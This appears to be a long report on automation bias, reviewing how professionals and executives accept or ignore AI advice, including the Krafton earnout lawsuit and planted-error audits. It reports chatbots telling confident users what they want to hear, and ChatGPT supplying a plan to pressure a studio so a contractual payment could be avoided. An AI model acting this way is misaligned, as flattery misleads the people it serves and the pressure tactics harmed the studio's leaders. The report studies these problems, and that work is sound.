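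This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it does not settle the question for chatbots. Gaube and colleagues gave everyone the same short advice and varied only the name attached to it, whereas a chatbot can supply a page of fluent reasoning for a wrong diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

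A bad acquisition costs a company the same whether the misleading advice came from an AI or a consultant. But whether people rely too much on AI in particular or on advice in general still matters for the choice of remedy. If they accept too much advice from any source, teaching them how language models work will probably achieve less than teaching them to examine recommendations in general. A colleague comments on a few proposals, while an AI system can advise every committee member on every proposal, so the same degree of deference to AI lets more errors through.

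According to *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*, Rodman and Zwaan have since argued that researchers should ask whether a person working with AI reasons better than a person alone. Answering that question requires knowing how well the person does alone, which several studies of professionals measured.

### Radiologists and pathologists

One well-known study did not. Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in 2023 in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a BI-RADS category, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were always right, to build confidence in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

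| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the mammograms unaided, so, as in the Pakistani trial, some of the drop may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from wrong suggestions. But that loss cannot plausibly explain all of such a large drop, because otherwise inexperienced radiologists working alone would choose the right category only one time in five. The drop probably overstates what would happen in a clinic, where users would soon lose confidence in a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

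Pathologists showed a smaller effect in an experiment that did record their unaided judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Some genetic tests are reliable only above a certain percentage. Participants first estimated alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with a prediction from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

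With AI, the typical error in participants' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues then counted how often a participant's estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold without AI but moved to the wrong side when the AI prediction was wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%. An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

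The 7% is a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so it is not comparable with the mammography figures. Schemmer and colleagues' measure excludes those cases and would give a higher rate.

Correct AI advice also moved a participant from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one in only 29 cases. So AI improved the average estimate, but by this count the changes of mind it prompted did slightly more harm than good to the decision that depended on the estimate. The same could happen if an AI made a company's sales forecasts more accurate on average but less accurate around the figure at which the company would decide to build a factory.

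Some of the 38 cases may not be automation bias. A person who estimates the same image twice will sometimes give answers on different sides of a threshold, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

The experiment also measured anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participant's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44. Under the countdown, they were 0.50 and 0.48. A weight near one half is reasonable for two independent estimates of similar quality, so the average alone does not show over-reliance. More worryingly, participants still moved towards the AI's prediction when it was less accurate than their own earlier estimate, although they moved less.

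Time pressure did not raise the 7% rate. The errors in those cases were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points against 19.4 without it, but each average rests on only 19 cases, so the difference could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that participants gave the AI more weight overall when they were short of time. A countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a working day, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

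### Nurses given good and bad predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who later had an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants reviewed cases without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

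Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Misled participants tended to treat emergencies as routine and routine cases as emergencies, including cases that participants without AI had handled easily. This rules out the explanation left open by the Pakistani trial, that people had merely lost the benefit of good advice, because the wrong predictions stopped participants from using a skill they had.

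Adding annotations to the AI's predictions made no significant difference to how well people caught wrong ones, and annotations shown alone had a similar but weaker effect than the predictions. Morey and colleagues found no sign that participants had stopped trying or had knowingly left the decision to the AI. They think the predictions changed how participants interpreted the patient's data. If so, reminding people to pay attention would have limited value, because the participants were already paying attention.

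The study's main weakness is that students made up 97% of the sample. The results also cannot show how often nurses would be misled on a ward, because that depends on how often a real system makes very misleading predictions. Morey concludes in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* that an organisation should test whether the people and the AI together can cope when the algorithm performs badly. An average over all cases would hide the answer, because many modest gains can outweigh a few disasters.

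### Recruiters and consultants

The evidence closest to ordinary business decisions comes from two experiments that the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua worked on. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, he hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates to decide which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, and told them to judge only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which applicants were good at mathematics and could mark every decision.

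He assigned the recruiters at random to work without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% and 100% of the time. Those with a system knew how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right, and then judged 32 without feedback. More accurate recruiters received a larger bonus, up to $20.

Recruiters using an AI system that was 85% accurate made less accurate decisions than recruiters using one that was 75% accurate. They spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to select the AI's choice automatically. Recruiters with the weaker system improved as they learned how to work with it.

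Dell'Acqua explains this with a model of the decision to check. The recruiter sees the AI's signal and either follows it or makes the effort to find the right answer. Checking is worthwhile only if the signal leaves enough doubt. The recruiter checks every application if the AI is useless and none if it is perfect, so all the decisions are right in both cases. If the AI is somewhere in between, some wrong signals are convincing enough for the recruiter to follow without checking. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but the recruiter also follows more of its signals unchecked, so the combined result can become worse before it becomes better as accuracy increases. The model overstates human judgement by assuming that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, though Dell'Acqua argues that the trade-off would remain without this assumption.

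Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it might be better for the human to be asleep at the wheel. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better system would have been right about 85% of the time. Recruiters with that system did worse than those with the weaker one, so they must have scored below 85%, unless the recruiters with the weaker system scored above 85%, at least ten points better than their AI. If the recruiters with the better system did score below 85%, they would have done better by accepting everything. On that reading, they paid attention only some of the time, and when they did, they tended to overrule correct recommendations. The lesson for a company would be to help people choose which advice to question. Deliberately buying a weaker AI, which the study appears to recommend, would be a strange way to do so.

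The other experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) by Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Some worked without AI and others used GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Some of the GPT-4 users also received a short introduction to using it well. In one part, consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

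The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants had to advise a chief executive on which brand to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to point to one answer, but careful reading of the interviews led to another. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4. The short introduction did not prevent this drop. Graders also rated the recommendations written with GPT-4 as higher quality, even though more of them were wrong, so an executive who reads only the recommendation could be misled.

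GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may handle the brand question easily, but they will fail at other tasks. The consultants could not tell from their instructions or GPT-4's prose which task it could do well and which it could not. Unlike the recruiters, they had no published accuracy figure to rely on.

### What makes automation bias stronger or weaker

Experience usually helps, but not reliably. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but their accuracy still fell by nearly half. Pathologists with more years in the field gave less weight to the AI's predictions. However, Gaube and colleagues found that neither physicians' years of experience nor any other personal characteristic they measured predicted who would follow wrong advice. Specialisation mattered more, since radiologists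 judged X-rays better than other physicians did. Even some physicians with high overall scores accepted every wrong diagnosis.

These findings suggest that knowledge of the particular task protects people against automation bias better than seniority does. A finance director with 30 years in manufacturing may notice a wrong forecast for a machining line but miss an equally wrong one for a software business.

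Workload seems to affect automation bias mainly through how hard the output is to check. Earlier reviews summarised by Romeo and Conti found that people accept more wrong output when verifying it takes more mental effort, even if they have only one task. In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially damaging when the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that doctors often overlook. Evidence on time pressure alone is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when hurried and another in which they relied less.

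People trust a system more when it has a good record, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. People can also lose that trust quickly, because failures, particularly the first, can damage it badly, according to Romeo and Conti. If a system has worked well for a year, people may therefore check it too little until it fails in public, then distrust it too much immediately afterwards.

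Accountability reduced automation bias in a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than others. But these were again students in a simulated flying task who knew that somebody would check, so the result may not apply to an executive whose decision nobody can evaluate for five years. Incentives may also have a limited effect, since recruiters with the better AI in Dell'Acqua's study still put in less effort even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

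AI training has had disappointing results in tests where the AI gave wrong advice. Neither the 20-hour course in the Pakistani trial nor the introduction given to the BCG consultants prevented performance losses. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture about AI's limitations and then worked on cases with a chatbot, but could not tell whether its influence had helped or harmed them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested another approach, attaching warnings to individual recommendations, with 72 AI-trained physicians.

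Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make users more accepting of an AI system without improving their decisions, and that technical or overly simple explanations can increase misplaced trust. They see more promise in making users check for themselves. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The researchers were surprised to see the effect so clearly in physicians.

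Romeo and Conti's review covers 19,774 participants, but it cannot show how common automation bias is. The review included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, and the researchers who ran them chose situations where the bias was likely. It also left out conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears.

A trial in routine care gives some reason to think that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The two groups also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. But physicians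 could still have accepted the occasional wrong assessment, and a comparison of notes would not reveal this unless such errors were common.

### Ignoring good advice

Under-reliance appears in the same professions, and sometimes in the same experiments. In the American trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could use a large language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, two points above those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access therefore gained almost nothing from a model that was much better at diagnosis.

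The difference may be partly due to how the doctors received the AI's advice. The American physicians could question a chatbot as they liked, and some may have asked for isolated facts or dismissed its conclusions. The Pakistani doctors could open a finished recommendation for each case. This would fit with under-reliance in the American trial and over-reliance in the Pakistani one, but the trials also differed in their participants and training, so the explanation is a guess. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial of GPT-4 in patient-care tasks, in which physicians did improve modestly.

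Experience protects people against wrong advice but also makes them more likely to reject right advice. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, experienced recruiters were the ones who benefited from the weaker AI. With the better systems they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, and their habit of relying on their own judgement was harmful when the AI was perfect. They all knew how accurate their system was. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists were reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the predictions were right.

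In a 2023 experiment, radiologists gave AI advice too little weight, according to The Health Care Blog (2023). The researchers, who included Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, thought that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. A perspective essay in JAMA, described by Medical Economics, argues from data in medicine and other fields that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. Both arguments are hard to apply to a company's largest decisions, because an investment committee can seldom establish that the AI is consistently better.

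A post on The Health Care Blog raises the question of whether the radiologists would also have discounted recommendations from a network of other doctors, which is the reverse of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection. There is some evidence that the radiologists would have. Rosbach and colleagues summarise general research on advice, in which people move only about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards someone else's, although moving about halfway would usually serve them better. The pathologists, who gave the AI a weight of 0.44, were more receptive to it than people typically are to one another.

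## What happens when executives consult AI

Clinicians and recruiters make the same kind of decision many times, whereas senior executives decide on acquisitions, factories and dismissals, which may each come up once in several years and seldom have an agreed right answer. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School draws a lesson for business leaders from Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, but the lesson concerns the combined performance of staff and the AI systems they use, not whether leaders themselves would stop checking AI advice.

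Some causes of automation bias should be weaker for executives. A recruiter can lose concentration while reviewing dozens of similar applications, whereas an executive who considers one acquisition a year has little chance to fall into a routine. Other causes should be stronger, such as the difficulty of checking the AI's answer. A five-year forecast for a new market is much harder to verify than a diagnosis. Executives may also trust a chatbot because it has written good emails for them, which is poor evidence that it can estimate what a competitor is worth.

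Executives also choose what to ask the AI. Each radiologist in the mammography experiment received one suggestion per image, but a chief executive can ask a chatbot how to justify a purchase, and ask again if the answer is disappointing. The people best placed to object usually work for the executive and would have to contradict their boss.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), published in Harvard Business Review, reports the best-known experiment on executives. The researchers showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. Each privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT alone. Afterwards, everyone submitted a revised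 forecast.

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the two groups began with similar expectations. ChatGPT users then raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, and a month later the revised forecasts proved less accurate than the originals. The discussion groups lowered theirs by about $2.20 and became significantly more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion groups became less likely.

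The researchers suggest several reasons. ChatGPT may have projected Nvidia's past rise into the future, and its detailed, confident answers may have impressed the executives. People in the discussion groups may have moderated extreme views to avoid looking naive. An experiment with two groups cannot separate these explanations, but a separate study supports the first. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models for short-term forecasts based on past returns and price charts. Returns on individual shares tend to reverse, but the models projected recent trends forward, and Chen, Green and colleagues found this difficult to correct. The forecasts were also too optimistic, with confidence intervals that were too narrow. Advice from a model with these faults would tend to push up forecasts for a rising share.

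The accuracy result depends heavily on how Nvidia's shares moved. Suppose a share stands at $100, and an executive forecasts $105 but raises this to $110 after consulting ChatGPT. The advice made her forecast worse if the price ends the month at $103, but better if it ends at $112. Everyone who forecast on the same day shared one outcome, so 300 people forecasting one share provide much less evidence about accuracy than 300 forecasts of different shares would. The evidence for the upward shift in forecasts is firmer, because it does not depend on what the market did next.

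The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without consulting ChatGPT or peers. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the gap of about $7.31 between the two groups' revisions is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT and talking to peers had different effects. But some of the $5.11 rise may have come from looking at a rising chart a second time. The evidence of overconfidence is even weaker, since people who gave forecasts with decimals may have copied the format of ChatGPT's answer. Researchers could test overconfidence better by asking each person for a price range they were 90% sure of and counting how often the price fell inside it.

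The ChatGPT model had no live market data. Many current chatbots can look up the latest price, but that removes only one source of error. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested four chatbots on share predictions and found financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information. With suitable guidance and supervision, the chatbots could outperform the market.

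A fall in accuracy does not by itself prove over-reliance. Whether an executive relied too much on ChatGPT depends on what it suggested, how far the executive moved towards that suggestion, and whether they had reason to doubt it. Executives who knew that the model lacked current data had such a reason.

In another forecasting experiment, reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasts by contrast became more accurate on average after participants received advice, in every part of the experiment. Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from an "enterprise" AI, 0.55 to a "personal" AI and 0.55 to a human expert, but the margins of error were wide enough that these differences could be due to chance. If people give advice about the same weight whoever provides it, whether consulting an AI helps or harms them will depend mainly on how good its advice is.

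### Who follows identical advice

In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, which predates ChatGPT, Christoph Keding and Philip Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. Advice from an AI system had a positive effect on the executives' choices and made them think more highly of the decision. They also trusted it more than advice from a person. Keding and Meissner attribute the effect to this trust and to an impression that a process involving AI was more structured.

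The title calls this over-reliance, which is debatable. A hypothetical investment has no outcome, so nobody can show that the executives who followed the AI were wrong. An executive who prefers an AI's recommendation to a person's may be assuming that the AI examined more data, which can be sensible. The experiment does show that the source of advice can influence an investment decision.

The physicians in the X-ray experiment, by contrast, did not make significantly different diagnoses when they thought advice came from an AI. This may be because they had an image to examine, while executives reading a short scenario have little information besides who recommends the investment. If so, the source of advice will matter most when there is little other evidence, as is often the case with strategic decisions.

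Higher trust does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to make a donation decision after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic (too eager to agree) than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. Unlike the executives' investments, these decisions had real consequences, which may have made people less willing to follow an adviser they rated highly.

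In another study, described in *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Meissner and Keding asked 140 senior American executives whether to invest in a new technology, and told them all that an AI system had recommended it. The executives said how likely they were to invest, how much they would commit and how much input they wanted from AI. Some said they would commit up to 18% more than others, depending on how they usually made decisions.

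Meissner and Keding sorted the executives into three types. Skeptics, who tend to be analytical, would not follow a system they did not fully understand, and risked overestimating their own judgement. Interactors treated the AI as one source among several. Delegators largely handed the decision over to the AI, which appealed to executives who habitually put decisions off. Meissner and Keding warn that delegators may use the AI's recommendation to protect themselves if the investment fails. Such a delegator may already know that the advice is doubtful, so training in spotting errors would not help much.

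Because everyone received the same recommendation from an AI, the 18% does not measure the AI's influence. Executives with different decision-making styles might have committed different amounts with no advice, or with the same advice from a consultant. The study also cannot show whether the skeptics or the delegators were right. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes research on employees who, like the skeptics, are reluctant to use algorithms. They may think the task does not suit an algorithm or find the algorithm too complex. A company that looks only for over-reliance would miss these employees.

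### Managers and boards in newer experiments

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a larger experiment, included the comparison that the Nvidia study lacked. In it, 976 managers in the United States and Britain each devised a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. They then revised the plan without AI, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with Aristotle, a system of three AI assistants designed to help people reason about strategy. Two strategy experts rated every plan before and after revision, without knowing who had used AI.

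The managers who worked without AI raised their own estimate of the plan's chance of success by about five percentage points, so thinking again was enough to make people more optimistic. The following changes are measured relative to that group:

| | With GPT-4o | With Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence in the plan (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
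| Experts' rating of quality (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |

The managers who used GPT-4o became a little more confident, and their plans improved. Those who used Aristotle became more confident, but the experts detected no improvement in their plans, so a board that took their confidence as a sign of quality would have been misled. After revising their plans, the managers gave them a 70% chance of success on average, which looks optimistic for any start-up.

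The effects varied with experience and education. Among the 184 people with at least ten years in management, Aristotle did improve the experts' ratings of their plans, by 0.42. The paper's summary says this happened "without confidence inflation", but its detailed results show these managers' confidence rising by 0.39, more than in the whole sample. Participants with doctorates raised their estimate of success by 8.4 points when they used Aristotle, with no significant gain in quality. These subgroups are small, and the researchers call the evidence exploratory.

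Few of the participants were senior executives, and on average they had four years of managerial experience. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. None of them had to defend the plan to colleagues or face the consequences if it failed.

Researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton compared a simulated board of AI systems with human groups discussing the same business case. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that the AI board outperformed the human groups. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, adds that the study compared six boards of human executives with one AI board, and that human experts and AI assessors judged them on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision and the use of facts. The human boards went back and forth over options and made little use of the papers they received in advance.

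No human board had an AI adviser, so the experiment did not test reliance. The assessors also judged the discussions and proposed decisions without later results to show which board had been right. As with the BCG consultants' recommendations, a clear and well-structured case is weak evidence of a good decision. The human boards' neglect of their papers is more relevant to oversight. Stanislav Shekshnia, one of the lead researchers, suggests that AI could summarise long board papers for directors. Directors who read only the summary would be prone to errors of omission.

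### Krafton and the $250 million earnout

A court case gives unusually detailed evidence of a chief executive using a chatbot on a real decision. In 2021 the South Korean video game publisher Krafton bought a studio called Unknown Worlds for $500 million. It also agreed to pay up to $250 million more as an earnout, a payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, so revenue of about $150 million would trigger the full amount. The contract left the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as fraud.

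The fullest account of what followed is the March 2026 judgment of the Delaware Court of Chancery, an American court that specialises in company disputes. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, the judge, Lori Will (2026), traces the dispute to May 2025, when Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing the studio's next game, Subnautica 2, that August would lead to an earnout of about $192 million, roughly twice what Krafton thought the studio was worth to it. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase and feared looking like a "pushover". He began to consider dismissing the three leaders.

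On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that dismissing them for cause would probably not remove the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit and damage Krafton's reputation. Kim consulted ChatGPT, then complained to Park about its answer that the earnout was difficult to cancel.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up an internal task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. In case no deal was possible, ChatGPT also advised Krafton to present the dispute as being about quality and fans' trust, secure the rights to publish the game, prepare material for a legal defence, and combine hard and soft pressure on the studio. Will found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month. It took control of the studio's account on Steam, the online shop where the game would go on sale, and posted a message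 falsely telling fans that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again. Negotiations stalled, and on 1 July Krafton dismissed all three leaders. The only reason it gave was that they planned to release the game too early.

Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She ordered it to restore Gill as the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence, 258 days according to Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*. Krafton told Kotaku that it disagreed with the ruling. A second phase was to decide damages, but the two sides settled in the summer of 2026. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* reports that Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to all the studio's staff and that Gill left again by mutual agreement. He said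 the development team would receive significantly more than the original deal promised.

### Over-reliance, or a goal already chosen?

Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million bonus*, calls the case a cautionary tale about AI-assisted decision-making. There is evidence for that reading, since Kim had a warning from a well-informed colleague but asked a chatbot anyway, then led his company through a plan that closely followed the chatbot's list. Gioino also writes that Kim bypassed his legal team. The judgment is less clear on this point, because Kim had involved Krafton's legal department by the end of May, and the department later wrote the letter setting out Krafton's demands to the founders.

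The order of events suggests that Kim was using AI to pursue a goal he had already chosen. He resented the contract and was considering dismissals before he received the advice described in the judgment. Someone who deferred to AI would have stopped when ChatGPT agreed with Park that the earnout was difficult to cancel, but Kim did not accept the answer. Will concluded that Krafton's real aim in June 2025 was to avoid the payment, and that it then looked for a pretext. Dhanawade and colleagues likewise say that the court treated the chatbot's recommendations as evidence of what Krafton intended.

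Kim may therefore have relied too little on ChatGPT for one question and too much for another. He rejected its answer on whether Krafton could escape the earnout, even though that answer was consistent with Park's warning. But he adopted most of its plan for putting pressure on the studio. Without ChatGPT, he might have chosen similar tactics, or he might have given up for lack of a plan. In the second case, ChatGPT would have made a bad decision possible without persuading him of anything.

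Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation he began after Park's warning. Those logs would show whether he asked if Krafton could avoid the payment or told ChatGPT that Krafton had to avoid it. The surviving evidence includes the strategy document, which he had shared with a colleague, and his messages to Park. In one message he wrote that ChatGPT "starts to answer" that cancelling was difficult, which could mean that its earlier answers had been more encouraging.

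The wording of a prompt matters because chatbots tend to agree with confident users. TechTarget describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which chatbots showed almost no sycophancy when users asked a question, but 24 percentage points more when users stated the same claim. The gap widened as users expressed more certainty. Chief executives are used to stating a position and having people act on it, and a chatbot may respond as if that position were settled. *Generative AI in Managerial Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that chatbots can detect ambiguities that managers overlook, but that people still have to manage the chatbots because of their limitations.

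Krafton's staff had doubts. Its creative director thought it would be better to release an early version of the game that year, as the studio wanted. Another employee told a colleague that people seemed to be making up excuses not to pay the earnout. Park raised her objections directly with Kim. None of them could overrule him, so a chief executive who was better informed or trusted AI less might still have acted the same way.

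An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the advice. Researchers would give executives a case like Krafton's, with a bonus for avoiding the payment, and assign them at random to a chatbot that warned against dismissals, a chatbot that supplied a takeover plan, or no chatbot. The two readings predict different results:

| What the executive receives | If executives defer to AI | If they have already chosen the goal |
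|---|---|---|
| A warning against dismissals | Few dismiss the leaders | Many dismiss them anyway, or rephrase the question until they get a plan |
| A takeover plan | Many dismiss the leaders | About as many as with the warning |
| No advice | Somewhere in between | About as many again |

If the plan led to more dismissals than no advice did, but the warning did not lead to fewer, the chatbot would be helping people do what they already wanted. Giving other groups the same plan or warning from a human colleague would show whether the effect was specific to AI.

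A company cannot rerun a real decision, but it can keep the complete chat log and a dated note of what the executive wanted and which options they preferred before opening the chatbot. At Krafton, Kim's messages to Park partly serve as such a note. They suggest that the goal was his own, but they do not show how much ChatGPT contributed to the tactics.

Testing whether executives catch errors in AI advice could also help, if some of the errors favour the outcome the executive wants and others go against it. An executive who wants to avoid a payment is likely to question a mistake that makes this look impossible and overlook one that makes it look easy. A test with only the first kind of error would make that executive look like a careful checker.

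## Planted-error tests

In a planted-error test, a tester gives decision-makers a mix of sound AI advice and advice the tester knows is wrong, and records whether they catch the errors. The tester knows the right answers because they made the errors. A company also doesn't have to wait for its AI system to go wrong, which happens about four times a year at the pump company.

### Running a test

The pump company's head of internal audit, who does not sit on the investment committee, could run a test in six steps:

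1. She collects old proposals with known outcomes, such as projects at a sister company, and changes the names and dates.
2. In some of them she changes one material point in the AI's advice and leaves the other papers alone.
3. She mixes the altered cases among sound ones at a low rate, no more than about one in 25, and sends them out with the committee's ordinary papers.
4. Each member records a decision and the reasons for it before discussing the case with anyone.
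5. She reveals the error before the committee meets and before anyone acts on the advice.
6. She shows each member which point was false, where the papers contradicted it and what the member had written.

A change is material if it is large enough to alter the right decision. Suppose the AI had recommended rejecting an old proposal for a machining line because the main customer's contract was about to expire. The auditor changes the advice to show four years left on the contract, a higher forecast return and a recommendation to approve. The contract, with its true expiry date, stays in the papers, so a member who opens it can catch the error. If nothing in the papers contradicted the advice, accepting it would not be over-reliance. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as a list of risks that leaves out an important clause in a lease.

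The auditor needs the reasons because the decision alone doesn't show whether a member noticed the error. One member may reject the machining line because he dislikes the supplier, without noticing the date. Another may notice the date and approve anyway, assuming that the AI has information that isn't in the file. The auditor should also count how often members reject sound advice, since a member who rejected everything would appear to catch every planted error.

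*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a test like this at a large academic hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 breast radiologists. They gave the images fictitious names and identity numbers and kept them out of official reports. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal result, the researchers explained that the case was a test. All 14 had agreed in advance to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case.

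### What to compare the results with

Suppose members make the right decision 45% of the time when the AI's advice is wrong. That could be alarming or normal, depending on how they would have done otherwise. The auditor therefore needs other members to decide the same cases with different advice. These figures are invented:

| What members receive | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Sound AI advice | 85% |
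| No advice | 70% |
| Wrong AI advice | 45% |
| The same wrong advice under a colleague's name | 50% |

Members did 15 percentage points better with sound advice than with no advice, and 25 points worse with wrong advice, because some gave up correct answers they would have reached alone. The physicians' trial in Pakistan measured only the difference between sound and wrong AI advice, equivalent to the 40-point gap here, which combines the benefit and the harm.

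The last row addresses the objection that a colleague's errors would have misled those physicians too. In this example, members did almost as badly when they thought a colleague had written the wrong advice, so most of the problem is that they accept bad advice from anyone. The advice has to be worded identically under both names, or the auditor will be comparing writing styles. A thorough test would also include good advice under the colleague's name, in case members pay less attention to that colleague's advice whatever its quality.

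The auditor should assign the versions to members at random, and no member should see the same case twice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 25 points of harm, she needs about 60 decisions in each group. To have the same chance of detecting the smaller, five-point difference between the AI and the colleague, she would need about 1,600 in each group. A company can realistically measure whether wrong advice harms its decisions, but it should probably leave the comparison with colleagues to researchers.

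### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a chatbot in three experiments at the Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

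In the first experiment, 121 people worked on the puzzles alone. Another 238 had GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, and briefly explain each answer.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gave the right answer | 71.0% |
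| Chatbot gave the wrong answer | 31.5% |

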